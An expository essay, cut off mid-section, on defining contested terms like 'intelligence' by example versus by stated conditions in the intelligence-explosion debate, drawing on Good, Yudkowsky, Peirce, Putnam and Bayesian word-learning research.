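# Defining contested terms by example in the debate over an intelligence explosion

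## Defining a word by listing cases and by stating conditions

An intelligence explosion is a conjectured process in which machines design better machines, which design better ones still, until they far surpass human intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965, and researchers have argued ever since about whether it could happen and how fast. They disagree partly about how hard it is to improve a thinking machine and how much each improvement helps with the next. The argument is also partly about words, because people use "intelligence", "self-improvement", "superintelligence" and "agency" in different senses, and choosing a sense can sometimes settle the question before anyone has looked at evidence.

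In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts a small case of this from his debate with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Lanier argued that calling computers "intelligent" was bad because it would encourage people to act more mechanically, and that AI was therefore impossible. Yudkowsky asked him to suppose that a program writes a program, which writes another, and that the last one builds its own molecular nanotechnology, flies to Alpha Centauri and starts constructing a Dyson sphere (a vast structure around a star that captures its energy). He then asked whether that program was not intelligent.

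Yudkowsky tells this story in a footnote, and Lanier might tell it differently. But in Yudkowsky's version, the two men hardly contradict each other. Lanier thinks people should not call machines "intelligent" because of what doing so does to people. Yudkowsky uses the word for whatever enables a thing to perform feats like building a Dyson sphere. Lanier's refusal to call the program at Alpha Centauri intelligent would not stop it from building one.

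### Extension and intension

In logic, a word's extension is everything it applies to, and its intension is the condition or rule that decides what it applies to. A speaker might be trying to convey either one. *Intension vs. extension*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, gives the test "does 2 evenly divide x?" as an example of an intension, with the numbers 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on as its extension. It also describes a neural network that sorts photographs into cats and non-cats. The intension is the network itself, with all its weights, and the extension is the set of pictures it accepts as cats. That set would almost certainly include some pictures that no person would call a cat and leave out some that any person would.

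Different intensions can share an extension. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but identify it in different ways. A teaching page from the University at Buffalo describes a four-year-old who believes that the morning star is a planet but has no beliefs about the evening star, having never heard of it. Similarly, two people might call all the same humans, apes and chess programs intelligent while following different rules, and find this out only when they disagree about a new kind of machine.

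An intensional definition states the conditions a thing must meet for the word to apply. For example, a bachelor is an unmarried man. An extensional definition, in the logician's sense, lists every member. *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?*, a post written with AI safety in mind, gives the countries of the European Union as an example. Often a complete list is impossible, as with the even numbers, which never end, or prime ministers, some of whom have yet to take office. The post compares both kinds of definition with ostensive definition, in which a teacher points out some examples and lets the learner generalise from them. Children learn concepts largely this way, according to the post.

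Yudkowsky (2008), in *Extensions and Intensions*, uses "extensional definition" to mean explaining a word by pointing to examples, "as adults do when teaching children", rather than the logician's sense of listing everything the word applies to. He thinks he picked up the idea in childhood from S. I. Hayakawa, who wrote *Language in Thought and Action*, though he is unsure. Readers objected in the comments that a few examples are not an extension, and that the proper term is "ostensive definition". They were right about the logic, but "ostensive" suggests physically pointing at something, and nobody can point at a machine that does not exist yet. From here on, this report uses "definition by example" instead of Yudkowsky's term, because it covers both pointing at cases and describing them.

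Yudkowsky's first example is the word "red". Someone who asks what red is may hear that it is a colour, and that a colour is a property of a thing, and then has to ask what a property and a thing are. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared this to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The alternative is to point to examples: a stop sign, a red shirt, a traffic light, blood from a cut, a business card, the red part of a colour wheel. Yudkowsky adds that the truly strict would also want the teacher to point at the sky and say "No". Without a counterexample, a learner might think "red" means "coloured", and more red examples would not correct the mistake because they are all coloured too.

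Some definitions fall between these two methods, and Yudkowsky borrows one from the American logician Charles Sanders Peirce. A chemistry textbook, Peirce wrote, may define lithium as the element whose atomic weight is very nearly 7, but an author with "a more logical mind" would tell the reader how to get some. The reader would look for a glassy, translucent mineral, grey or white, that is very hard, brittle and insoluble and gives a crimson tinge to a dim flame. After grinding the mineral, fusing it and treating it with acids, the reader would convert it to a chloride, melt that and run a current through it. This would produce a globule of pinkish silvery metal that floats on gasoline, which is a specimen of lithium.

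Peirce's recipe for lithium is intensional in that it states conditions in words, but a reader who carries it out ends up with an example of lithium. Yudkowsky calls the recipe a treasure map, and thinks that most definitions outside mathematics are maps of this sort. The recipe also works for a reader who has no theory of what lithium is, and it would still have worked if chemists had later revised the atomic weight.

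### Why neither kind conveys a whole concept

For Yudkowsky, the intension of his own concept "tiger" is the neural pattern that classifies what he sees as a tiger or not. The extension is everything he would call a tiger. He cannot convey either in conversation, because the pattern is far too large to put into words and he cannot point to all the tigers he has seen, let alone all those he would recognise.

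So the listener gets only part of the meaning and has to guess the rest. If Yudkowsky points to one tiger and says "tiger", the listener may take him to mean "dangerous animal", "male tiger" or "yellow thing". If he gives only the description "dangerous yellow-black striped animal", the listener may picture giant hornets. One commenter on the essay remembered a Korean acquaintance who had spoken English for some time and correctly described stop signs and blood as red, but was astonished to learn that pennies are not red.

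Peirce had reached a related conclusion in his Lowell Lectures of 1866, in a passage that Awbrey reprints in *EXCERPTS*, an online collection of source texts. Anyone who tries to list the things a term covers (its extension), or the content of the term, has to take the items in groups, and so may count some twice and miss others. Our knowledge of either is therefore "somewhat indeterminate". Peirce distinguished this from what the extension and content would be if our knowledge were perfect. For a word like "intelligence", the gap between what we know and what we would know with perfect knowledge is presumably wide.

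Yudkowsky gives an exception by inventing the word "huragaloni" and defining a concept as the sentences he had published containing that word as of 4 February 2008. The only such sentence was the one the reader had just read. For ordinary words he recommends a "crossfire" of both methods, and each removes errors that the other lets through. If a speaker points at a tiger and also says "dangerous striped animal", the pointing rules out hornets and the description rules out "yellow thing". The listener could still take the word to mean "male tiger", so the speaker also needs to point at a tigress. Even using both methods doesn't guarantee that every error is removed.

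A speaker cannot choose a word's examples and its conditions independently. If she defines Mars as a huge red rocky sphere that has about a tenth of the Earth's mass and is one and a half times as far from the Sun, she still has to investigate whether anything in the sky fits. If she instead points at a red light in the night sky and says "That's Mars", she has to investigate whether any description is true of it, including "the God of War". People who stipulate both the examples and the conditions have usually made an unacknowledged claim about the world, which is Yudkowsky's explanation for why arguing that something is true "by definition" is so popular.

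### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The debate over an intelligence explosion began with an intensional definition, one that states conditions. The version usually quoted comes from Good (1965), who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", however clever. The idea is a little older. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) notes that Alan Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that Good described the mechanism in 1959, before he had a name for it.

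1. The design of machines is one of these intellectual activities.
2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
3. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would be left far behind.

Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people will ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

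Good's definition opens with the word "Let". In a text of about 1902, also among those that Awbrey collects, Peirce points out that a definition of the form "let so-and-so mean such-and-such" is in the imperative mood. It is a command, and commands are neither true nor false, so nobody can refute Good's definition. One can still doubt that anything will ever meet it, or that the explosion follows.

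Much of the second step follows from the word "all". If the machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, and design is one, then it surpasses people at design, and no experiment is needed to show this. Stated conditions have this advantage over samples, and a commenter on *Extensions and Intensions* raised it against Yudkowsky by asking how anyone does deduction on a set of examples. The deduction also depends on which condition is stated. Good mentions in passing that people sometimes define intelligence as the ability to adapt to new circumstances. If that definition replaced his own condition, the second step would fail as it stands, because a machine might far surpass people at adapting and still be a poor engineer. Someone would have to argue from evidence that the ability to adapt brings the ability to design with it.

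Good defined the ultraintelligent machine by a strict condition, but he did not believe that words generally work that way. Two sections later he discusses the philosopher John Wisdom's remark that an animal is called a cow if it has enough cow-like features, and that there may be no single feature it must have. Good bases what he calls a "probabilistic definition" on this remark. Let p₁, p₂, …, pₘ be the probabilities that the object has each of m qualities; the object belongs to the class of cows if some function f(p₁, p₂, …, pₘ) is positive. On this account, a cow that has lost a leg is still a cow because its other qualities make up for the loss. His definition of an ultraintelligent machine covers "all" intellectual activities, so a machine that fails at one of them does not qualify. If Good had defined the machine the way he defined a cow, more things would have qualified, and the step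 from ultraintelligence to machine design would have been a probable inference instead of a deduction.

Good's definition does not settle the third step, because it does not specify how much better each machine would be than the last. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine is the best that people could build. Since it is a better designer than people are, it can build something better than itself, and that successor, being a better designer still, can presumably do the same. The gains might grow with each round, or they might dwindle.

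Yudkowsky takes this to be the central question, and calls it the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment. Suppose the first improvement has size 1, and each improvement makes possible a next one k times as large. The total is then 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on. If k is one half, the total never exceeds 2, however many rounds the machines complete. If k is 1, every round adds the same amount. If k is 1.1, each gain is a tenth larger than the one before, and the total grows past any limit. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, stated the condition as a "proportionality thesis", which says that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

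The letter k comes from nuclear engineering, where it stands for the number of neutrons that each neutron produces. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, k reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. A small share of those neutrons emerged after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without counting them, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky uses the reactor to illustrate how a tiny difference in returns, or in how soon they arrive, can separate a process that people can supervise from one they cannot. He says he is not offering it as evidence about AI.

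Yudkowsky sketches three positions on what k is for machine intelligence. The most pessimistic about growth is the "intelligence fizzle", in which a machine that spends an amount of work w on improving itself gets back only the logarithm of w, because most problems become exponentially harder. If w is 1,000, the return is about 6.908. Reinvesting that raises the return to 6.915, where it stays after the next round. The middle position puts k slightly above 1, as in the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI would then speed growth up gradually. Yudkowsky defends the third position, that k is well above 1, because an AI could reinvest its gains in faster processing, more hardware and better algorithms for its own thinking, which humans could never do with their brains. The choice between these positions matters for policy because, if the third is right, people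 may have no time to react.

Even here the definition of intelligence matters, because k has to be a ratio of something. Yudkowsky notes that giving an unchanging chess program exponentially more computing power produces only a linear increase in how many moves ahead it can search. The same program's returns shrink badly if measured in moves ahead, but keep pace with the added computing power if measured in positions examined. A person who equates chess intelligence with either quantity has therefore partly decided whether returns diminish. Yudkowsky avoided this by posing the question with examples of what intelligence does and leaving any exact definition to the theories that compete to answer it.

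## Yudkowsky's proposal to pose the question by example

Yudkowsky sets out his method in "On (Extensionally) Defining Terms", section 1.1 of the 2013 paper. He expects readers to ask what he means by "intelligence" and what sort of AI counts as reinvesting its gains. He promises to try to answer, but asks them to treat any definition he gives as part of his own theory of the intelligence explosion.

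Yudkowsky compares himself to an early scientist who has just asked why fire is hot and is then asked what "fire" means. He thinks it would be presumptuous for the scientist to define fire as the release of phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed escaped from things as they burned. It would be wiser to point at a burning heap of sticks and say that, for now, "fire" means the "bright orangey-red hot stuff" coming from it. The scientist may add that fire is really the release of phlogiston, as long as everyone understands that this is part of the answer and not of the question.

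Phlogiston turned out not to exist, and Antoine Lavoisier showed in the 1770s and 1780s that burning things take up oxygen from the air. If "fire" had meant the release of phlogiston, nothing would ever have been on fire, and the scientist's question would have been about something that never happens. Defining "fire" by pointing at the burning sticks avoids this problem, so Lavoisier's theory can be a rival answer to the question the phlogiston theorists asked. It also helps while the dispute is still going on, because a chemist who doubts phlogiston can study the same flames as one who believes in it. Under the phlogiston definition, she would have to start by denying that there was any fire.

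For intelligence, Yudkowsky uses brains as the example instead of the heap of sticks. He suggests posing the question in terms of the "smartish stuff coming out of brains", which can play chess, price bonds, persuade people to buy the bonds, invent guns, and work out gravity from some wandering lights in the sky. He adds that a machine with a great deal of this stuff might invent molecular nanotechnology. The variety of examples helps because someone who heard only about chess and gravity might take "intelligence" to mean book learning, which the example of selling bonds rules out.

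He treats "self-improvement" the same way. He has in mind an AI, or a population of AIs, that rewrites its own code, writes a successor or an entirely new AI, builds a better chip factory, or earns money and spends it on server time. Some of these stretch the literal meaning of the word, since a program that rents more servers has not changed its own code, and one that writes a new AI has arguably improved something other than itself. But each leaves more problem-solving ability "sloshing around the system", which is roughly the condition Yudkowsky gives at the end of his list. He therefore uses both examples and a condition, as he had recommended for ordinary words, though he keeps the condition deliberately loose. He would even allow the word to cover genetically engineered people or people with brain–computer interfaces, but he sets them aside because brains, which he likens to undocumented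 spaghetti code, are so hard to edit.

### The Dyson sphere remark and Lanier's complaint

Such loose wording would be a poor start for most scientific papers. Yudkowsky defends it by remarking that if something is powerful enough to build a Dyson sphere (a structure enclosing a star), it hardly matters whether we call it intelligent. The people in this debate want to know whether machines will have enormous effects on the world, and how quickly. They can leave the borderline cases of intelligence unsettled, because a machine that powerful would not be one of them.

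The remark applies less well to the machines that would start the process. Yudkowsky guesses that an intelligence explosion would need much more than an improved optimizing compiler (a program that makes other programs run faster) but much less than an AI with the talent of the mathematician John von Neumann, working faster and on more things at once than any human could. A machine in that range might be a borderline case of intelligence, and anyone who wants to know how close such machines are has to decide which of their abilities to look at.

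Yudkowsky also uses the Dyson sphere in his retort to Lanier, which he has told more than once. In an earlier version, quoted in *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* (2011), the two were on a panel and Lanier was arguing that to call a machine intelligent was "bad poetry, or something along those lines". Lanier's published worry, quoted in Edge's *Man Versus Machine* (2008), is easier to take seriously. He writes that treating technology as if it were autonomous is "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy", and he sees no difference between machine autonomy and people abdicating their responsibility. A program that flies to Alpha Centauri doesn't refute this. Lanier could say that some people wrote the program and let it go, and that calling it intelligent makes it easier to forget them.

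Yudkowsky and Lanier also recorded a video conversation in 2008. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post *BHTV Jaron Lanier and Yudkowsky*, one viewer summed up Lanier's case as the pragmatic argument that people who believe in strong AI have written bad software and will probably continue to. Another viewer wondered whether Lanier says "intelligent" when he means "conscious". If so, Lanier could grant that the program builds the sphere and still deny that it is intelligent.

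### Efficient cross-domain optimization

Yudkowsky usually defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", and he explains the phrase starting with "optimization".

Optimization is the ability to steer the future towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue steered games towards positions that it counted as wins, while Garry Kasparov tried to steer them elsewhere. Natural selection also optimizes, in that it produces organisms that replicate far better than anything a random string of DNA would build. Yudkowsky thinks we use this concept when we can predict where a process will end up but not how it will get there. If a friend drives you to the airport in a foreign city, you can predict that you will arrive at the airport but not which turns your friend will take. Deep Blue's programmers could likewise predict that it would win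 but not which moves it would make, because knowing its moves would have made them at least as good at chess as it was.

"Cross-domain" distinguishes people from animals and from Deep Blue, which could only play chess. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can look at both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure.

Natural selection also works in many domains, so Yudkowsky needs the word "efficient" to distinguish it from human engineering, which is faster and uses less computation. He suggests that human engineering has these advantages because people can reason abstractly about a whole range of possible designs without trying each one. He presents this explanation as a hypothesis about human intelligence and leaves it out of the definition, much as his scientist leaves phlogiston out of the meaning of "fire".

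Optimization can be measured in bits by dividing the number of possible outcomes by the number at least as good as the one achieved, then taking the base-2 logarithm. An outcome in the best eighth scores 3 bits, and one in the best thousandth scores about 10. In the comments on Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence* (2008), a reader tested this measure on two tasks. The first is to output ten million identical binary digits. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The second is to output ten million binary digits that make a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so success scores lower, yet composing a song seems much harder.

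Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because we see at once that a very short program solves it. It would be the harder task for someone who tried strings at random and learned only whether each had passed. This is a fair defence of the measure, but it means the measure does not match what people find impressive. Yudkowsky accepted that, and said one should build the notion of impressiveness out of the more primitive notion of optimization.

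Yudkowsky has more trouble defining "efficient". At first he divided optimization by the resources used, but he admits in the same essay that this is "handwaving". Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion calculations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both get the same score, although the second may be much better designed. He concludes that he may have to settle for ranking minds by how well they do with equal resources, without quantifying the difference. That is still enough to rank human engineers above natural selection, because he says they would produce far better things than biology has if they were given 3.85 billion years and 10⁴⁴ experiments.

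*Economic Definition of Intelligence* also lists what Yudkowsky wants from any definition. It should not be "parochial to humans", as an IQ test is; he imagines the Wright brothers trying to build an aeroplane using a "Fly-Q" test standardised on pigeons. It should give credit for creative shortcuts, such as plucking the opponent's queen off the chessboard. It should give a very high score to something that can build its own Dyson sphere, but not to something that couldn't build a wooden wagon even if it had hands and wanted to. Here he is testing the definition against examples, and he would reject a formula that scored the second thing above the first.

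### Why the definition belongs to the theory

In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky warns that he invented this definition for other work and that it might not suit the intelligence explosion. His main worry is that it measures something we can rarely observe. We can estimate the brain size of *Homo erectus* from skulls, but we have no record of how narrow a target those brains could hit in a space of possible solutions. He thinks it may be wiser to reason about kinds of growth that relate more directly to the historical evidence we have.

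Another reason to keep the definition out of the question is that it describes intelligence as steering towards preferred outcomes, so anyone who accepts it has already agreed that an intelligent machine behaves as though it had preferences. People who dispute that can still ask how quickly the smartish stuff might grow.

*Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* uses the same phrase differently. It asks readers to substitute "efficient cross-domain optimization" wherever they see "intelligence", and says their own definitions will not matter for what follows. This is a reasonable way to prevent misunderstanding, and Good did the same with his ultraintelligent machine. But it makes every later claim depend on the formula, including the awkward division by resources.

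Yudkowsky has since changed the formula. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins with a physicist who explains "engine" by pointing at a rocket engine, a combustion engine and a hamster wheel, and then at a rock, which is not an engine. The physicist offers a definition only when pressed, saying that an engine turns other kinds of energy into motion. Yudkowsky and Soares then describe the work of intelligence as prediction and steering. Steering is much like the old optimization, but they now treat prediction separately because they think it behaves differently. Two minds that are very good at predicting the sky will agree about its colour, whereas two equally skilled generals may want opposite things. On this account, the stock market does part of the work of intelligence because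 it predicts share prices, though it would be odd to say that it steers towards anything. The examples of intelligence from 2013 would introduce the new account just as well. If the question had been defined as one about efficient cross-domain optimization, changing the formula would have changed the question.

### Definitions as claims about where to draw a line

Yudkowsky still allows definitions, but he says that whoever offers one is also claiming that its boundaries help to predict what will happen. He imagines a "smartish computer-thingy" that does something mysterious to its own code for a week, can then predict how proteins fold, and uses that ability to build its own nanotechnology. He says a definition of "self-improvement" that excludes this machine is the wrong one. He objects on these grounds to two formal definitions, from Matt Mahoney and Selmer Bringsjord, that would make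 self-improvement very slow or very demanding.

Good's definition likewise cannot be refuted, but Yudkowsky thinks it draws attention to the wrong thing. A machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity would be enough to start an explosion, but he thinks an explosion would require far less. Natural selection produced human beings without being able to write a computer science paper. An AI might be excellent at designing AIs but poor at charming people. Good's condition may therefore be met only after an explosion, which would make it a poor sign that one is coming.

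Yudkowsky took the idea that definitions can be mistaken from his earlier essay *Where to Draw the Boundary?* (2008). Its main example is an invented word, "electromugnetism", which covers lightning, compasses and Franz Mesmer's "animal magnetism" (now known as hypnosis) but leaves out light. Someone who asks how electromugnetism works will struggle, because hypnosis is unrelated to the other two and light, which is related, is missing. Things that seem unrelated can also belong together, and it took a scientific discovery to show that breathing and fire do. The essay applies the same idea to lists. People once counted dolphins as fish, and Yudkowsky says dolphins should come off a list that also has salmon, guppies, sharks and trout. He dismisses as game-playing the objection that a list is only a list and so cannot be wrong.

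One reader of that essay objected that nobody can judge a definition without knowing what it is for. A florist, for example, might want a word for red flowers, whatever their ancestry. The 2013 paper answers this objection by naming a purpose, which is to predict an intelligence explosion. A definition of intelligence that doesn't help with that might still be useful in a school or a court.

### Could a defender count anything as a success?

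A sceptic may object that this makes the intelligence explosion too easy to defend. If self-improvement is whatever produces more smartish stuff, a believer could point to a better compiler or a booming chip industry and claim that the explosion has begun. Yudkowsky himself rules out one such claim. The economist Robin Hanson has modelled an economy run by software copies of human brains, and concludes that it would double in size roughly every few months. Yudkowsky says that such a speedup is a different thesis, because Hanson's model includes nobody smarter than the smartest existing human.

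In his fuller reply, Yudkowsky demands that each side of the debate state its view as growth curves, which relate inputs, such as computing power or years of research, to outputs. Each side should also say which curves it thinks history has ruled out and state any other assumptions it needs. He wants people to start with a range of curves, discard those inconsistent with history, and see what the rest predict, rather than look for the single curve that best fits the past, since nobody knows enough to find it.

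One version of the view that returns on intelligence are logarithmic holds that each equal step in ability takes ten times as much input as the one before. Yudkowsky points out that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If the two steps were about equal, and if time is a fair measure of evolution's input, this version is false. A defender of the view can dispute either assumption, and Yudkowsky calls his own comparison "incredibly oversimplified". But the defender now has to say which assumption is wrong, and the argument is about fossil evidence rather than the meaning of "intelligence".

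The demand still leaves some looseness. Yudkowsky warns that a theory can be perfectly formal and still have so much "flex" in its relation to experience that people argue over whether its predictions came true, as they often do in macroeconomics. His own evidence has some of this flex. In *New report*, his 2013 announcement of the paper, he takes the growth of our ancestors' brains as evidence that extra brain was becoming more worth having, presumably because its wiring had improved, and not as direct evidence of how intelligence scales with brain size. Two people could therefore agree on the size of every skull and still draw different curves because they disagree about what skull size indicates. Yudkowsky also lets each side choose its own notion of "output", so the demand works only if people commit themselves before seeing the data. Otherwise, a side could choose a notion that protected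 its view from almost any result.

One forecast in the paper shows why it is useful to keep a measure of intelligence separate from intelligence itself. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec calculated that a computer would need about a hundred teraflops, or a hundred trillion operations a second, to equal the human brain. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, several years earlier than he predicted, but none could think like a person. If people had defined machine intelligence as computing power, Moravec would have been right by definition. Because they could compare the computers with what brains do, they could see that the machines lacked human intelligence despite having the predicted computing power.

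Yudkowsky admits that he cannot answer every form of the objection. Someone might argue that a superintelligence will find opportunities we have never thought of, so we can't trust any limit we put on it. This argument seems impossible to defeat, which he regards as a fault because it makes the argument "insensitive to reality". He says his case for an explosion is meant to stand without it. But he doesn't know what procedure would let people discover that no such opportunities existed, if that were true.

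### Do the examples already contain a theory?

The examples may assume a theory of intelligence that favors an intelligence explosion. "Hot stuff coming out of that heap of sticks" describes something that anyone nearby can see and feel. "Smartish stuff coming out of brains" goes further, because it treats chess, salesmanship and astronomy as products of a single stuff, which a machine could have "in large quantities". A machine that gets more of this stuff should improve at everything, including the design of machines. But if intelligence is many separate abilities, progress in one may do little for the others. Deep Blue seems to count against the single-stuff view, since it beat Kasparov at chess, the first example on the list, and could do nothing else.

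Yudkowsky could reply that pointing at fire carried the same risk. Someone might have pointed at the sun as well as at burning sticks, since both are bright and hot. Later scientists would have had to take the sun off the list because it isn't burning, but they could have kept the question about the sticks. A list is a guess about what belongs together, and people can correct it. But a defender who may revise the list can also drop any case that causes trouble. Taking dolphins off the list of fish was legitimate because people had learned something about dolphins, and any change to the list of intelligent feats should have to meet the same standard.

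We can at least say what discovery would count against the list. *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares intelligence with strength. If arm strength, grip strength and success in fights turned out to be uncorrelated, people could fairly call "strength" a worthless concept and drop it. Likewise, if skills in chess, bonds and physics turned out to be unrelated, in people or in machines, Yudkowsky's examples would be another electromugnetism. We would then have to ask about the returns on each ability separately, beginning with the ability to design AI.

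## How a few examples can fix what a word refers to

Yudkowsky's list of intelligent feats works as a definition only if readers generalise from it roughly as he does. They may generalise differently, because any set of examples fits many meanings.

Ludwig Wittgenstein described the difficulty of defining a word by pointing in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher points at two nuts and says "That is two". The pupil may think "two" names this pair of nuts, or their colour. The teacher can add that two is a number, but this helps only a pupil who already knows what numbers are. Wittgenstein thought that pointing can explain a word once the learner understands roughly what role the word has in the language.

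W. V. Quine gave a harder version of the problem in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist studying an unknown language sees a rabbit run past and hears a speaker say "Gavagai". "Rabbit" is the obvious translation, but the word might also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the history of a rabbit". Pointing at a tigress can correct someone who thinks "tiger" means "male tiger", but pointing at more rabbits will not help the linguist, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and its present stage. The linguist could ask whether this is the same gavagai as before, but would first have to translate the speaker's word for "same", which is no easier. Quine concluded that even if the linguist knew everything about how the speakers behave, several translations would still fit.

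People often learn words from a few examples. Philosophers have mostly tried to explain what makes a word refer to one kind of thing rather than another, while psychologists have tried to explain how listeners guess which kind is meant.

### Words that refer to a hidden nature

In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam proposed an account of words for natural kinds, such as water, gold and tigers. The members of a natural kind belong together because of what they are like, whatever people think of them. In their account, someone applies a word to some samples, meaning it to cover everything of the same kind, and other people pick the word up. The word then refers to whatever shares the samples' underlying nature, even if nobody knows what that nature is. The stuff in rivers and rain is H₂O, so people who talked about water in 1700 were talking about H₂O, long before chemists worked out its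 composition.

Putnam supported this with a thought experiment about a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes has a different and complicated formula, XYZ for short. Before modern chemistry, a woman on Earth and her counterpart there might have had the same thoughts about what they drank. Putnam held that "water" still referred to a different substance for each of them, because they had learned the word from different samples. If "water" had meant "clear liquid that people drink and that fills lakes", the word would have covered both liquids for both women.

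On this account, people can use a word to refer to something even if they know little about it or have false beliefs about it. Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, gives the example of someone who introduces the word "platypus" while believing that the animals are not mammals. This person still seems to refer to platypuses, since otherwise the belief would not be a mistake about them. In the same way, chemists with opposed theories of burning could argue about the same fire.

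Speakers can also rely on experts to fix what a word refers to. Most people could not tell gold from a good imitation, but they can talk about gold because jewellers and chemists can tell the difference. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour, and *Avoiding Conflict*, an article on how speakers coordinate without sharing concepts, connects it with how people's command of a word varies with their expertise. It is less clear who the experts on "intelligence" would be, since psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers all have some claim to expertise.

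"Intelligence" also differs from "water" in that the hidden nature of the samples may matter less than what they can do. A machine might play chess, price bonds and work out gravity by a process quite unlike anything in a brain. If "intelligence" referred to the hidden nature of the samples, this machine would not be intelligent, just as XYZ is not water. Yudkowsky's remark about the Dyson sphere suggests that he would reject this conclusion, because he cares about what intelligence can do. Putnam left some room for such choices. He imagined finding animals on Mars that looked just like tigers but had a chemistry based on silicon instead of carbon, and he said that whether they were tigers would depend on the context. Presumably a zookeeper could count them as tigers even if a geneticist did not. Someone who wants to forecast the effects of thinking machines is in the zookeeper's position,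 because those effects depend on what the machines can do.

### One sample, many kinds

Any sample belongs to many kinds at once, which creates what philosophers call the "qua problem", from the Latin for "as". Papic imagines pointing at her cat and saying "I dub this a 'mammal'". The cat is also feline, soft and orange, so the problem is to explain why the new word applies to it as a mammal rather than as any of those other things.

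Any example has many properties, but Max Deutsch argued in 2023 that this poses no real problem for fixing what a word refers to. When hot acid breaks a glass beaker, the beaker breaks because the acid is hot, not because it is acidic. Similarly, suppose Adam meets a large, loud animal in a forest and says "I dub this an 'elephant'". According to Deutsch, Adam speaks because the animal is an elephant, not because it is loud, so the word refers to elephants.

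Papic replies with a common test that counts a property as relevant to an effect if the effect would not have happened without it. The liquid's heat passes, since cold liquid would have left the beaker whole. But the thickness of the glass and the beaker's shape pass too. This is not a problem for the beaker, because its breaking doesn't need to have only one cause. But Adam's word has to refer to one property of the animal, and several pass the test. Being a mammal is one of them, since an animal that was not a mammal could not have been an elephant.

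People do often single out one cause, as when they blame a house fire on a fallen candle and not on the oxygen in the room. Papic answers that this choice depends on the interests of whoever is explaining the fire, so it cannot objectively fix what a word refers to.

Another defence is that the word may refer to the kind that explains most of what the speaker noticed. Being a cat explains why the animal has whiskers, hunts and looks the way it does, whereas being a mammal explains only some of this. This seems right about why "cat" doesn't mean "mammal", but it is less convincing about why "cat" doesn't mean "Siamese". If the first cat was Siamese, being a Siamese explains everything that being a cat does, and also the colour of its coat.

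Many philosophers, including Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, who made the qua problem well known, have settled for a hybrid view, in which the speaker also has some description in mind. If Adam intends to name a species of animal, his word cannot refer to loudness or to greyness. But requiring a description leaves less room for the speaker to be wrong about what he is naming. Suppose, in Papic's example, that kangaroos turned out to be angels. If whoever introduced "kangaroo" meant it for a species of animal, it would seem to follow that there are no kangaroos, when we would rather say that kangaroos are not what we thought. Its defenders also have to explain how "animal" got its own meaning, and children usually learn "dog" first.

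Yudkowsky's practice resembles the hybrid view. His loose condition about problem-solving ability lets readers rule out most other things brains produce, such as heat and bad moods, without accepting a theory of how problem-solving works.

The samples may also not share a single nature. People had carved and traded jade for thousands of years before the French chemist Alexis Damour showed in 1863 that the name covered two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in composition and crystal structure. The samples didn't settle what "jade" should mean after that. People went on using the word for both minerals, though they could have kept it for one and called the other an imitation.

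The word "jade" covers two different minerals. If intelligence turns out to be like jade, ordinary speakers could keep using one word for it, as a jeweller can sell both minerals under one name. But a theorist studying how intelligence grows would have to treat its components separately, just as a chemist asking for the melting point of jade would have to say which mineral she meant.

### The size principle

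Building on work by Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths, the psychologists Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) asked in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* what a rational learner should conclude from examples of a word. A child hears an adult call Max, a passing Dalmatian, a "dog". For all the child knows, the word could mean all dogs, all Dalmatians, all spotted things, or all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse. Now suppose the word is an unfamiliar one, "fep", and the next three feps are Dalmatians too. These examples don't rule out "dog" or "animal" as the meaning, since every Dalmatian is both. But if "fep" meant "dog", it would be a strange coincidence that all four were Dalmatians.

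The learner can quantify this coincidence with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. She gives each candidate meaning h a prior probability, which reflects how plausible it was before she saw any examples. She multiplies that by the likelihood, which is the probability of the examples if h were correct. She then rescales the results to add up to 1.

The likelihood of a meaning h depends on how many things it covers, written |h|. If someone draws the examples at random from everything the word applies to, the chance of drawing any particular thing is 1/|h|, and the chance of drawing a particular series of n examples is 1/|h|ⁿ. If h leaves out any of the examples, its likelihood is 0. The narrowest meaning that fits all the examples therefore has the highest likelihood, and its advantage grows with each example. Xu and Tenenbaum call this the size principle.

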